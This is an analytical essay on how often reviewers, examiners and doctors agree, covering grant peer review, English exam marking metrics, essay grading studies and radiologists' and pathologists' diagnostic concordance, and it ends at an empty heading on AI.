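Reviewers for the Marie Curie Actions, a European Union program for research training and mobility, appear to agree much more. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, analyzed 24,897 proposals. Three reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 100 before meeting to agree on a final score. For the median proposal, the three scores differed from their mean by an average of 5.4 points. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.67.

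Reviewers' typical distance of 5.4 points from their own mean shows less agreement than it seems to, because most proposals got similar scores. Final scores averaged 79.8 with a standard deviation of 11, so the typical distance was half the standard deviation. The ICC of 0.67 takes this narrow spread into account. It is about twice the NIH figure if it describes a single reviewer. If it describes the average of three, it corresponds to 0.40 for one reviewer, only slightly better than at NIH.

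Some features of the program may have raised agreement. Reviewers marked each proposal on four or five criteria, and a formula with fixed weights combined the marks into a total, so reviewers had less room to weigh the same strengths and weaknesses differently. The sample also included weak proposals, which avoided the range restriction in Pier and colleagues' study. Finally, 83% of the proposals were for individual fellowships, where the applicant is one of the criteria, and reviewers may find it easier to agree on a person's record than on an idea. Their scores were closer together for fellowships (a median deviation of 5.2 points) than for training networks (6.3) or partnerships with industry (7.3).

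None of this establishes why reviewers disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors tested had only small effects.

The Marie Curie reviewers disagreed more about weak proposals than about strong ones. This seems to contradict the NIH evidence, but a gap between two scores matters little if both are too low for funding. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications, yet pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of these and only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. As with conference papers, reviewers agree more on what to reject than on what to accept.

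### Do better scores lead to better research?

Disagreement among reviewers matters less if the final scores still predict which projects will succeed. Li and Agha tested this in 2015 on about 130,000 grants funded by NIH. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* includes their study with annotations. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, grants that scored one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant produced 19% fewer high-impact publications, received 15% fewer citations and led to 14% fewer patents.

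A reanalysis that Gigerenzer and colleagues also cite found that this advantage was almost entirely confined to the best 2% of scores. Between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, scores essentially did not predict later success. Among all grants at the 20th percentile or better, if one grant was taken from the more successful group and one from the less successful, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more successful grant 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. University Affairs reports that percentile ranks explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity.

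The two analyses are compatible. Explaining 1% of the variance means a correlation of about 0.1. That is enough to produce clear differences in averages across thousands of grants, but it barely helps in choosing between two applications.

Range restriction also affects these studies, because they can only follow up projects that were funded. If scores predicted productivity equally well at every level and followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 within the top 20% would correspond to about 0.2 across all applications. Reviewers may therefore be better at screening out weak projects than these studies can show. But even the signal in the top 2% may not reflect better ideas. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that well-known applicants may benefit from the Matthew effect, by which past success attracts further rewards. These applicants' reputations could raise both their scores and their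 later citations.

The usual funding cutoff falls within the range where scores predict so little. A funder that could support well over 20% of applications would rarely have to rely on such fine distinctions.

### Lotteries and review by applicants

One response is to make the role of chance explicit with a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weaker proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. Hamilton reports that Pier's team suggested this for NIH. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the Swiss National Science Foundation have both used lotteries to choose among proposals that had passed review.

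A lottery gives applicants near the cutoff the same chance whether or not they are famous, and it saves reviewers from making distinctions they can't make reliably. But it ignores any information in the scores of the proposals it chooses between. How much this lowers the winners' merit depends on how many proposals go into the draw. Suppose again that scores follow a bell curve, that three reviewers' average has a reliability of 0.61, and that a funder can support 20% of applications. If it funds the top 20%, the winners' merit, as reviewers in general would judge it, will average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. If it funds the top 10% outright and draws the remaining winners from the next 20%, the average falls only to 1.02. Drawing all the winners from the top 40% lowers it to 0.75.

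Another response is to get more reviews by asking applicants to judge each other's proposals. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Applicants as reviewers*, evaluated a trial by the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, in a program for unconventional research in the humanities and social sciences. The applicants reviewed 140 proposals, with about ten reviews each. The foundation dropped each proposal's highest and lowest scores and ranked the proposals by the average of the rest. Separately, the foundation's staff cut the same 140 proposals to 70, and a conventional panel chose from those. Ten proposals were selected on the applicants' scores and eleven by the panel, but only three were on both lists.

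Butters and colleagues tested how stable the applicants' choices were by drawing new samples from the existing reviews 500 times and recalculating the ranking each time. On average, 5.49 of the ten winners kept their place. No proposal won every time, and 74% of all proposals won at least once.

A new group of reviewers would probably change the list even more than resampling did, because resampling reuses the scores that produced the original winners. Differences between proposals accounted for only 8.9% of the variance in scores, so the average of ten reviews has a reliability of about 0.49. Under the bell-curve assumption, a new group of applicants would choose only about three of the same ten proposals. The same calculation predicts that 5.4 of the ten would survive resampling, almost exactly what Butters and colleagues found. Two groups of applicants would probably have overlapped as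 little as the applicants and the panel did, so the small overlap with the panel is not evidence that panelists and applicants wanted different things.

Dropping extreme scores raised the proposals' share of the variance to 19.1%, but the increase is partly automatic, because trimming removes the scores that disagree most. Trimming also guards against applicants who mark down their rivals. A few applicants consistently scored well below the other reviewers, and trimming removed most of those scores.

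The applicants spent 1,763 hours reviewing, compared with 279 hours for the whole panel process, but they finished in about six weeks instead of 13 or 14. Differences between reviewers, mainly in how harshly they scored, accounted for 20.0% of the variance, more than twice the share due to the proposals themselves. Removing these differences entirely would raise the reliability of ten reviews only from 0.49 to about 0.55. The gain in practice would be smaller, because each applicant reviewed only four or five proposals, too few to reliably tell harsh reviewers from those who received weak proposals.

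## Would another examiner give the same essay the same grade?

Examiners' grades for the same school essay also vary widely, and researchers have studied the problem for over a century. The grades vary even though marking an essay seems easier than reviewing a grant proposal, since the work is finished, many students have answered the same question, and a written scheme often sets out how to award the marks.

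### The early studies

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 high school teachers and asked them to mark each out of 100. They analyzed 142 replies according to *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011), or 147 according to *The world has changed since 1912, but have our grading practices?* (2013). The marks ran from 64 to 98 for the first paper and from 50 to 97 for the second. About 15% of the teachers failed one of the papers, and 12% gave the same paper more than 90.

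Ranges like these exaggerate the typical disagreement, because they depend on the two most extreme teachers and widen as more teachers take part. If the marks followed a bell curve, two teachers picked at random would have differed by about 7 points on the first paper and 10 on the second, which is still enough to change a grade. Schools' different pass marks don't explain the disagreement, since teachers whose schools passed students at 70 gave about the same median marks as those whose schools required 75.

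Brimi repeated the experiment in 2008 with teachers from a single American school district, all of whom had trained in the same method of assessing writing. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave one student's essay scores from 50 to 96. By the same bell-curve calculation, two of them would typically differ by about 11 points. This doesn't prove that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison and each teacher decided how many points each quality was worth. The essay argued for banning abortion, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have affected their marks.

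*What We Know About Grading* summarizes another early study of why grades varied. Differences between schools' standards had no influence, and differences between teachers' overall standards had some. Differences in the weight teachers gave to elements such as content and form mattered more, as did teachers' inability to tell apart papers of nearly equal merit. In the terms used for noise, differences in harshness (level noise) mattered less than differences in what teachers valued (pattern noise) and inconsistency.

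In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton studied what readers value in writing and how educated people differ when nobody controls how they grade. They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. With 53 readers, even moderate disagreement would spread the grades across most of the scale, so the median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is more informative. It is close to the figures for journal and grant reviewers. Range restriction can't explain the low correlation, because the students' ability varied widely. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.75 would require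 averaging the grades of seven readers.

Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds sets of readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together. The readers agreed substantially on the essays' general merit, but they also fell into five "schools of thought", which gave most weight to ideas, organization, style, mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) and wording respectively. An essay with original ideas and poor spelling could therefore get a high grade from one group and a low grade from another, even if both were equally strict on average.

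These groups accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards, but more than half of all the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so they did not simply divide by profession. Earlier, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) had found three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays, but these could have arisen by chance.

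### How England measures its marking

Modern public examinations are much more controlled. In England, students take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and private and charitable exam boards mark the exams under a regulator, Ofqual. Ofqual uses data from the boards' own quality checks to measure how consistently examiners mark. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes the method and gives the results for the 2017 exams, which Ofqual published in 2018.

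1. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each.
2. The board mixes these answers, called seeds, into the examiners' work. They typically make up about 5% of it, and examiners don't know which answers they are. The student receives the definitive mark, whatever the examiner gives.
3. For each question, the researchers subtract the definitive mark from each examiner's mark. They calculate the mean of these differences, which shows whether examiners are too lenient or too harsh, and their standard deviation, which shows how much they scatter.
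4. To get figures for a whole qualification, they add up the means and the variances (the squared standard deviations) of all the questions.
5. They assume that errors in the total mark follow a bell curve. For each possible total, they calculate the probability that the error is too small to push the student across a grade boundary.
6. They average these probabilities, giving more weight to the totals that more students received. The result is the probability of receiving the definitive grade.

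The boards also use the seeds during marking. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a board may stop an examiner whose mark for a seed is far off, retrain them, and correct their earlier marking.

Adding variances in step 4 assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is reasonable when different examiners mark them. Independent errors partly cancel when the marks are added. If a paper has ten questions worth 10 marks each, and the standard deviation is 1 mark per question, the standard deviation of the total is √10, or about 3.2 marks out of 100. That is 3.2% of the available marks, compared with 10% on each question. For the same reason, Rhead and colleagues found that grades for whole qualifications were always more consistent than grades for the separate papers.

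The data covered 16.4 million markings, nearly all of which were of seeds. The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 for every qualification.

Mathematics does better mainly because it has many short questions with one right answer, and physics is similar. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), an earlier version of the report, found that examiners gave exactly the definitive mark to 95% of the physics seeds in 2015. Across all subjects, exact agreement fell steeply as questions carried more marks.

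### Why the width of a grade matters

A student's chance of receiving the definitive grade depends on the grade boundaries as well as the marking. Suppose an examiner gives 55 marks to a script that should get 60. The student still gets the right grade if that grade runs from 52 to 68, but drops a grade if it runs from 56 to 64.

The table shows the probability of receiving the definitive grade when examiners' errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks and no overall bias:

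| Definitive mark | Grade 8 marks wide | Grade 16 marks wide |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the grade | 68% | 95% |
| 2 marks from a boundary | 62% | 69% |
| On a boundary | 48% | 50% |
| Average, if marks are spread evenly | 61% | 80% |

The examiners are equally good in both columns. Narrow grades put more students near a boundary, so the same errors change more grades. A subject can therefore have a low probability because its exam didn't spread out students' marks, even if its examiners were careful. Merging grades would raise the probability, but universities and employers would learn less from each grade, and a student who fell on the wrong side of a boundary would lose more.

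### Is one grade in four wrong?

In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* (January 2019), Sherwood, a consultant, weighted Ofqual's results by the number of students in each subject and found that about 75% of grades matched the definitive grade. He read figures of about 74% for economics and 56% for history from Ofqual's chart. He concluded that about 200,000 A level grades and over 1.3 million GCSE grades were wrong each year.

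In *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019), Ofqual rejected the word "wrong", arguing that many answers, especially essays, have no single right mark, so more than one grade could be "a legitimate reflection of a student's performance". Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* lists four reasons why examiners disagree. Two are errors: failing to follow the procedure and lapses of attention. The other two, uncertainty about what a student's answer shows and about what the question is meant to assess, can leave several marks equally defensible. Rhead and colleagues point out that the boards record only one definitive mark for each seed (a pre-marked answer used to monitor examiners), and that accepting other legitimate marks would raise the probabilities of agreement.

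Curnock Cook, a former director of an earlier English exams authority, adds in *How reliable are exam grades?* that students and schools accept nearly all grades. She notes that only 9,910 of 846,885 AS and A level grades, just over 1%, changed in one year after reviews or administrative corrections. But this is weak evidence of reliability, because schools don't challenge most grades, and a review corrects marking errors but doesn't raise a legitimate mark just because another legitimate mark would be higher. Sherwood counters in an article for Tes that 38.8% of reviews of marking corrected an error, and asks how many errors remain in the work that nobody reviewed. But schools presumably ask for reviews of the marks that look most doubtful, so the error rate elsewhere is probably lower.

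Ofqual is right that a grade can differ from the definitive one without anyone having made a mistake, but that doesn't help a student whose grade depends on which examiner marked the work. In a reply to Curnock Cook, Sherwood imagines a GCSE English script that could legitimately receive 35, 36 or 37 marks. If grade 4 starts at 36, a student given 35 gets a grade 3 and has to retake the exam, while a student given 36 or 37 passes. FE Week published an estimate that about 23,400 of 120,026 students with a grade 3 in English would have received a 4 from a senior examiner. In 2026, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported a higher estimate. Many other students pass who would have failed with a senior examiner.

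The one-in-four figure probably understates how much a grade depends on the examiner, because it compares an ordinary examiner's mark with the definitive mark rather than with another ordinary examiner's. In the example with grades 8 marks wide, an examiner matches the definitive grade 61% of the time, but two examiners with independent errors match each other only 49% of the time.

The seeds may also be easier to mark than most answers. Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, tested this for Ofqual by having up to eight examiners mark the same 100 complete scripts for each of 23 exam papers. They compared each total with that of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. The table gives the standard deviation of the differences, as a percentage of the available marks, for papers that both studies covered:

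| Subject | Seeds | Same 100 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Biology GCSE | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| English language GCSE | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Economics A level | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| English literature GCSE | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| English literature AS | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| History AS | 11.2 | 14.8 |

The papers ranked in almost the same order under both methods (a correlation of 0.94), but the scatter was about a third larger when examiners marked complete scripts. Holmes and colleagues suggest that senior examiners avoid ambiguous answers when they choose seeds. They also suspect that examiners took less care when no student's grade was at stake, so the true scatter probably lies between the two columns. But they excluded 24 of the 173 recruited examiners because the principal examiners judged their marking problematic. Excluding people who disagree with the principal examiner makes agreement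 look better, although boards also stop some examiners during real marking.

Rhead and colleagues found that examiners in England agreed exactly with the definitive mark on six-mark questions at a rate within the 46% to 75% range reported in other countries. That rate was stable from 2013 to 2017. Ofqual (2025) still describes marking in England as generally good and comparable to that in other systems.

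### Harshness, drift and the choice of question

An examiner's harshness is easy to measure by averaging the differences between their marks and the definitive ones. In England, it seems to be a small part of the problem. Holmes and colleagues simulated having different examiners mark the different questions in each script, so that no one examiner's harshness affected the whole total. The standard deviation fell by only 10% on average, from 2% in mathematics to 15% in English language, which reduces the variance by about a fifth. Harshness may account for somewhat more than that, because mixing examiners only partly cancels it when a paper has few questions.

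The principal examiner was sometimes the outlier. On one history paper, the other examiners gave on average 11% of the available marks more than the principal examiner did. Team leaders, who are more senior, were typically 6.6% away from the principal examiner's total, only slightly closer than ordinary examiners at 7.4%. One person or a small group sets the "definitive" mark, and other experienced examiners may consistently disagree with it.

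Drift is a change in one examiner's standards over time, such as growing stricter during a long session. Boards can detect it because they insert seeds throughout the marking period, but Rhead and colleagues pool all the seeds, so their results don't separate drift from other inconsistency. Holmes and colleagues gave each examiner the scripts in a different random order so that the sequence wouldn't distort their comparison. They could not rule out that the principal examiners' standards had shifted in the eight months since the real exam. Drift can also happen over years. Brimi quotes the writing teacher Peter Elbow, who noticed more mistakes per page every year even though each new class was as unskilled as the last.

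The choice of question affects grades in two ways. Some questions are harder to mark consistently, but Ofqual's method hides this because it treats all the optional questions as one. More importantly, a student might write a good essay on one topic and a poor one on another. Seeds measure only whether examiners agree about the answers students wrote, so a probability of 0.96 in mathematics does not mean that 96% of students would get the same grade on a different paper.

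### More examiners or more questions?

Generalizability studies measure both problems at once. Several examiners each mark several pieces of work by the same students, and the researchers divide the variation in marks among its sources. They can then predict how reliable a test would be with more examiners or more tasks.

Suppose real differences between students have a variance of 4. Differences in how well each student does on particular tasks add 3, examiners' differing reactions to particular students' writing add 0.5, and everything else adds 2.5. One essay marked by one examiner then has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 3 + 0.5 + 2.5) = 0.40. If a second examiner marks the same essay, the last two sources of error are halved but the task variance stays at 3, so reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 3 + 0.25 + 1.25) = 0.47. If each student instead writes a second essay, marked by a different examiner,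 the number of markings is the same but all three sources of error are halved, and reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 1.5 + 0.25 + 1.25) = 0.57.

These numbers are invented, but the order of the results doesn't depend on them. For the same number of markings, spreading examiners over more essays always works at least as well as having them all mark one. The size of the advantage depends on how much students' performance varies between tasks. Generalizability studies of writing and other practical tests have usually found that performance varies more between tasks than marks vary between trained examiners. Unlike double marking, though, extra tasks take up students' time.

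### Deciding which of two essays is better

In comparative judgment, a judge reads two scripts and decides which is better, instead of giving each a mark. Many judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model then gives each script a score, choosing the scores that best explain the judges' decisions. In the usual model, the probability that script A is judged better than script B depends only on d, A's score minus B's, and equals e^d / (1 + e^d). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A's score is one unit higher.

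Comparative judgment removes the effect of harshness, since even the strictest judge has to choose one of the two scripts, but judges can still differ in what they value. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.31, as in Diederich's study, and follow a bell curve, the readers will put two essays in the same order only about 60% of the time. Each script therefore needs many comparisons.

Ofqual compared ordinary marking with two forms of comparative judgment, one in which judges compare scripts in pairs and one in which they put several scripts in order. It reports that all three methods produced very similar rankings. Comparative judgment is therefore a plausible alternative for long answers, but the similar rankings give little reason to think it is more accurate. Someone still has to decide where in the ranking each grade begins.

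Some systems save effort through adaptive pairing, which matches essays that have done about equally well so far. Comparing close competitors is more informative than comparing essays with an obvious winner. Critics object that this inflates the model's reliability estimate. If judges tossed a coin to choose between equally good essays, and each round paired essays with the same record, one essay out of eight would win all three of its comparisons. Its last win would be against another unbeaten essay. Beating a strong opponent raises an essay's score more, so the model would place this lucky essay further ahead than if opponents had been chosen at random. The top and bottom essays may never meet after that, which leaves little chance to correct the mistake.

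Reported reliability depends on how widely the scores are spread compared with their estimated error. Adaptive pairing artificially widens the spread, so reliability can look high even when the ranking is mostly luck. A safer test is to have two separate groups of judges rank the same scripts and check how well the rankings correlate, much as NeurIPS did with its two committees.

### Computers as examiners

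Automated essay scoring uses a program to replace or supplement the examiner. Curnock Cook suggests that AI could provide a second mark for millions of answers at a fraction of the cost of human double marking. Developers usually test these programs by comparing their marks with human examiners' marks, and the result depends heavily on which human marks they use. The less reliable the human marks are, the lower the highest correlation a program can reach with them. A program's marks could correlate at most about 0.56 with those of one of Diederich's readers, but up to about 0.90 with the average of ten readers' marks.

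A program that always gives the same essay the same mark also removes the luck of which examiner a student gets. But if it gives long essays too many marks, for example, it will do so for every student, and running it again will not reveal the error. Seeds, which are essays that senior examiners have already marked, could expose this if they included short, excellent answers and long, poor ones.

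## How often do doctors agree about the same scan or tissue slide?

Researchers can test radiologists' accuracy as well as their agreement, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up will usually show whether a woman who had a mammogram has breast cancer. They can't test essay graders this way, because an essay has no true mark. They can also give every radiologist the same image, so a difference between two readings can't come from the patient, as it can when two psychiatrists interview the same person.

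### Reading mammograms

Elmore and colleagues (1994) had ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. Biopsies had confirmed breast cancer in 27 of the women, and the other 123 showed no sign of it in three years of follow-up. Individual radiologists would have sent between 74% and 96% of the women with cancer for immediate further tests, and between 11% and 65% of the women without it.

Howard (1994), in *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, analyzed the same readings in more detail. The radiologists classed each mammogram as normal, probably benign, indeterminate or suspicious for cancer, and all ten chose the same category for only nine women. The median agreement between two radiologists was 78%, but this measure counts similar categories as partial agreement. In Howard's example, two radiologists who scored 78% had chosen the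 same category for only 47% of the women.

For a quarter of the women, at least one of the ten radiologists recommended routine follow-up while another recommended a biopsy. That figure is high partly because ten radiologists form 45 pairs, and a case counts if any one pair disagrees. Two radiologists picked at random disagreed this badly about 3% of the time, which better describes the risk to a patient whose mammogram only one radiologist reads.

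Most of the ten radiologists were professional contacts of the research team. A larger study randomly selected 50 accredited American mammography centers and had 108 of their radiologists read the same 79 mammograms. The share of cancers they detected ranged over at least 40 percentage points, and the share of cancer-free women for whom they recommended a biopsy ranged over at least 45.

### Skill and threshold

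A radiologist who sends more women for tests will detect more cancers, even without being any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Suppose a radiologist recommends tests whenever their suspicion about a mammogram passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits (women with cancer sent for tests) but also more false alarms (healthy women sent for tests). On a graph of hits against false alarms, the radiologist's results are a single point, and changing the threshold moves that point along a curve called the ROC curve. A more skilled radiologist has a higher curve, with more hits for the same rate of false alarms.

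The table gives an invented example in which suspicion follows a bell curve. To the more skilled reader, women with cancer look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than healthy women. To the less skilled reader, they look on average one standard deviation more suspicious.

| Threshold | False alarms, either reader | Hits, more skilled reader | Hits, less skilled reader |
|---|---|---|---|
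| Low | 31% | 93% | 69% |
| Middle | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| High | 7% | 69% | 31% |

Two equally skilled readers can disagree often if one sets a low threshold for calling a scan suspicious and the other sets a high one. Readers of different skill can also detect the same share of cancers, so the detection rate alone doesn't show how skilled a reader is. The more skilled reader with a high threshold and the less skilled reader with a low one both detect 69% of cancers, but the less skilled reader sends over four times as many healthy women for tests.

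The area under the curve measures skill separately from the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The invented readers have areas of 0.92 and 0.76. The first is realistic, since *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reports 0.92 for a curve fitted to radiologists' scores from a mammogram study.

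In the random sample of 108 radiologists, the areas under the ROC curve differed by as much as 0.11. With an area of 0.81 instead of 0.92, a reader at the middle threshold would detect about 60% of cancers instead of 84%. That difference in skill would account for a gap of about 24 points, but the observed spread in detection was 40 points, so the radiologists probably differed in their thresholds too.

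Howard's radiologists described both kinds of difference when eight of them met to discuss six mammograms on which they had disagreed. One mammogram showed an asymmetry around the nipple of a woman who turned out not to have cancer. One radiologist had read it as malignant. Another had called the mammogram normal and admitted, "I didn't see it." A third considered the asymmetry tolerable. The radiologists had all noticed some calcium deposits and accepted the same criteria for suspicious ones, but they disagreed about whether these deposits met the criteria.

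Differences in detection also appear in ordinary practice. OBG Management (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms of women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer. Individual radiologists detected between 27% and 100% of the cancers in the mammograms they read. Detection varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-alarm rates, which suggests that they differed in skill. But they read different women's mammograms, about 290 each on average, and few of those would have shown cancer. The median radiologist detected 79% of cancers, and someone with that long-run rate could easily detect anywhere from 60% to 100% of a batch of 15 by chance. For this reason, *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of AI for lung cancer screening, compares only radiologists who had read at least 15 cancers.

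Skill can also affect which threshold a doctor chooses. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) modeled how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Their results suggest that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false diagnosis, so less skilled ones set lower thresholds to avoid missing cases. In the invented example, the less skilled reader could match the more skilled reader's 84% detection rate only by sending half of all healthy women for tests.

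Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Skill explains nearly 80% of the variation in how often they miss it, according to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows. If these estimates are right, requiring all radiologists to use the same threshold for diagnosis could do harm, because the less skilled ones would miss more cases. Chan and colleagues conclude that improving skill would work better than uniform guidelines.

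### Reading biopsies

A pathologist's reading of tissue under a microscope usually settles the diagnosis. Researchers therefore have no better test to compare it with, and typically use the consensus of an expert panel as the reference standard.

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) found that 115 pathologists from eight American states agreed with a panel of three specialists on 75.3% of their readings. Each pathologist read 60 of 240 breast biopsies, with one slide per biopsy. The specialists had first diagnosed all 240 independently and then met to settle their differences. The diagnoses fell into four categories, from least to most severe: benign tissue; atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer confined to the milk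 ducts; and invasive cancer.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Pathologists less severe | Pathologists more severe | Panelists' own first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Agreement was lower still for skin. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, tested 187 pathologists on 240 biopsies of moles and melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer). Each pathologist read 48 slides. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again in a different order, without being told they had seen them before. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each called for.

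| Class, with an example | Agreed with the panel | Another pathologist agreed | Same pathologist agreed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary mole | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| III: melanoma in situ (not yet invasive) | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 77% | 83% |

The first column of figures groups slides by the panel's diagnosis, and the other two group them by a pathologist's first reading. In all three, agreement is highest at the two ends of the scale and lowest in class II. Tissue changes gradually from harmless to malignant, and experts chose where to divide that range into categories. A slide near a dividing line can fall on either side, like an essay near a grade boundary.

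Most of the disagreement about skin slides is occasion noise rather than a result of different training or standards. Two pathologists chose different classes for 45% of the slides, but a single pathologist reading a slide twice also chose different classes 33% of the time, so nearly three quarters of the disagreement would remain if all stable differences between pathologists disappeared. Breast pathologists are also inconsistent with themselves about atypia, the borderline category. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which they repeated their own diagnosis after six months for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia.

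These differences affect treatment. A woman with atypia may need closer monitoring or preventive drugs, while a diagnosis of DCIS can lead to surgery, radiation or hormone therapy. For skin lesions, the recommended margin of healthy tissue to remove increases from under 5 millimeters in class II to at least 1 centimeter in class IV. Elmore started the skin study after three pathologists gave three different readings of her own biopsy, from benign to invasive melanoma.

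### Do these studies exaggerate the disagreement?

Many pathologists objected to the breast study because it seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong, Halasey reports in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*. That figure is open to doubt, partly because the test contained more hard cases than ordinary practice does. Atypia made up 30% of the slides but only 4% to 10% of real breast biopsies. Kopans (1994) likewise argued in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation* that the design of the 1994 mammogram study amplified disagreement. In that study, 18% of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

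Elmore and colleagues recalculated the skin study's results for a typical mix of biopsies, 83% of which are in class I. They estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses in practice, compared with 52% in the test. But it would confirm only 26% of class II diagnoses, 35% of class III and 51% of class IV. The objection therefore applies to the overall rate of disagreement and not to the low agreement on classes II to IV.

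Pathologists in both biopsy studies also worked alone from one slide, whereas in practice they can examine more tissue, order special stains or ask a colleague. This probably lowered agreement, although the breast panel chose the slide that best represented its diagnosis, which should have raised it. Asking a colleague helps only if the pathologist recognizes that a case is difficult. In the breast study, pathologists agreed with the panel 63% of the time when they wanted a second opinion and 82% when they didn't. They wanted one for about a third of their readings, so nearly half of their disagreements with the panel were in cases where they would not have asked for one.

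Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, used consecutive rather than hand-picked cases: 792 skin lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals had suspected of being melanoma. Eight experts with a median of 34 years of experience sorted images of the tissue into four categories. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and kappa was 0.70, which corresponds to about 80% agreement between any two experts. But they were unanimous on only 10 of 73 melanomas in situ. Among invasive melanomas up to a millimeter thick, a third got fewer than five matching votes, compared with under 4% of thicker ones. The hospitals' own pathologists, who had diagnosed the lesions in routine care, disagreed with the panel on 14.9% of them.

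A more fundamental objection is that the panel could be wrong. The three breast specialists initially agreed unanimously on only 75% of the biopsies, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. In 17 cases, the panelists had initially disagreed and the panel's diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' diagnosis in those cases barely changed the results. In the skin study, at least 40% of readings in the three middle classes differed from the reference diagnosis, whether the reference was the panel's diagnosis, the most common reading among specially trained participants or the most common reading among all participants.

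The choice of panel matters more for deciding whether the pathologists or the panel made the error. In the skin study, 42% of all readings were less severe than the panel's diagnosis and only 6% were more severe. Pathologists may be missing dangerous lesions, or the panel may be judging lesions too severely. When the eight experts in Haggenmüller and colleagues' study had no majority, the most experienced expert decided alone, and this expert diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others. The researchers have released their images and diagnoses to AI developers, so a system trained on them could learn that expert's tendencies as if they were facts.

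### Other medical decisions

Doctors also disagree about treatment. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, reviewed 14 studies from specialties including urology, neurosurgery, rheumatology and intensive care. In one of these, a 1982 survey, Rutkow asked surgeons twice whether they would operate in the same described cases. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed with one another in only 5 of the test cases, but over 95% agreed in 8 of 9 control cases. Like pathologists reading slides, the surgeons agreed almost unanimously on some cases and disagreed widely on others.

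The review shows that noise occurs in many specialties, but not how common it is. Dlugos and colleagues searched one database for "noise" or "random variability" together with "medical decision making", so they missed most research on agreement, including all the mammogram and biopsy studies above. Most of the 14 studies were surveys or observational studies, and some compared doctors who treated different patients, so part of the variation may have been justified.

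### Does AI make readers agree more?

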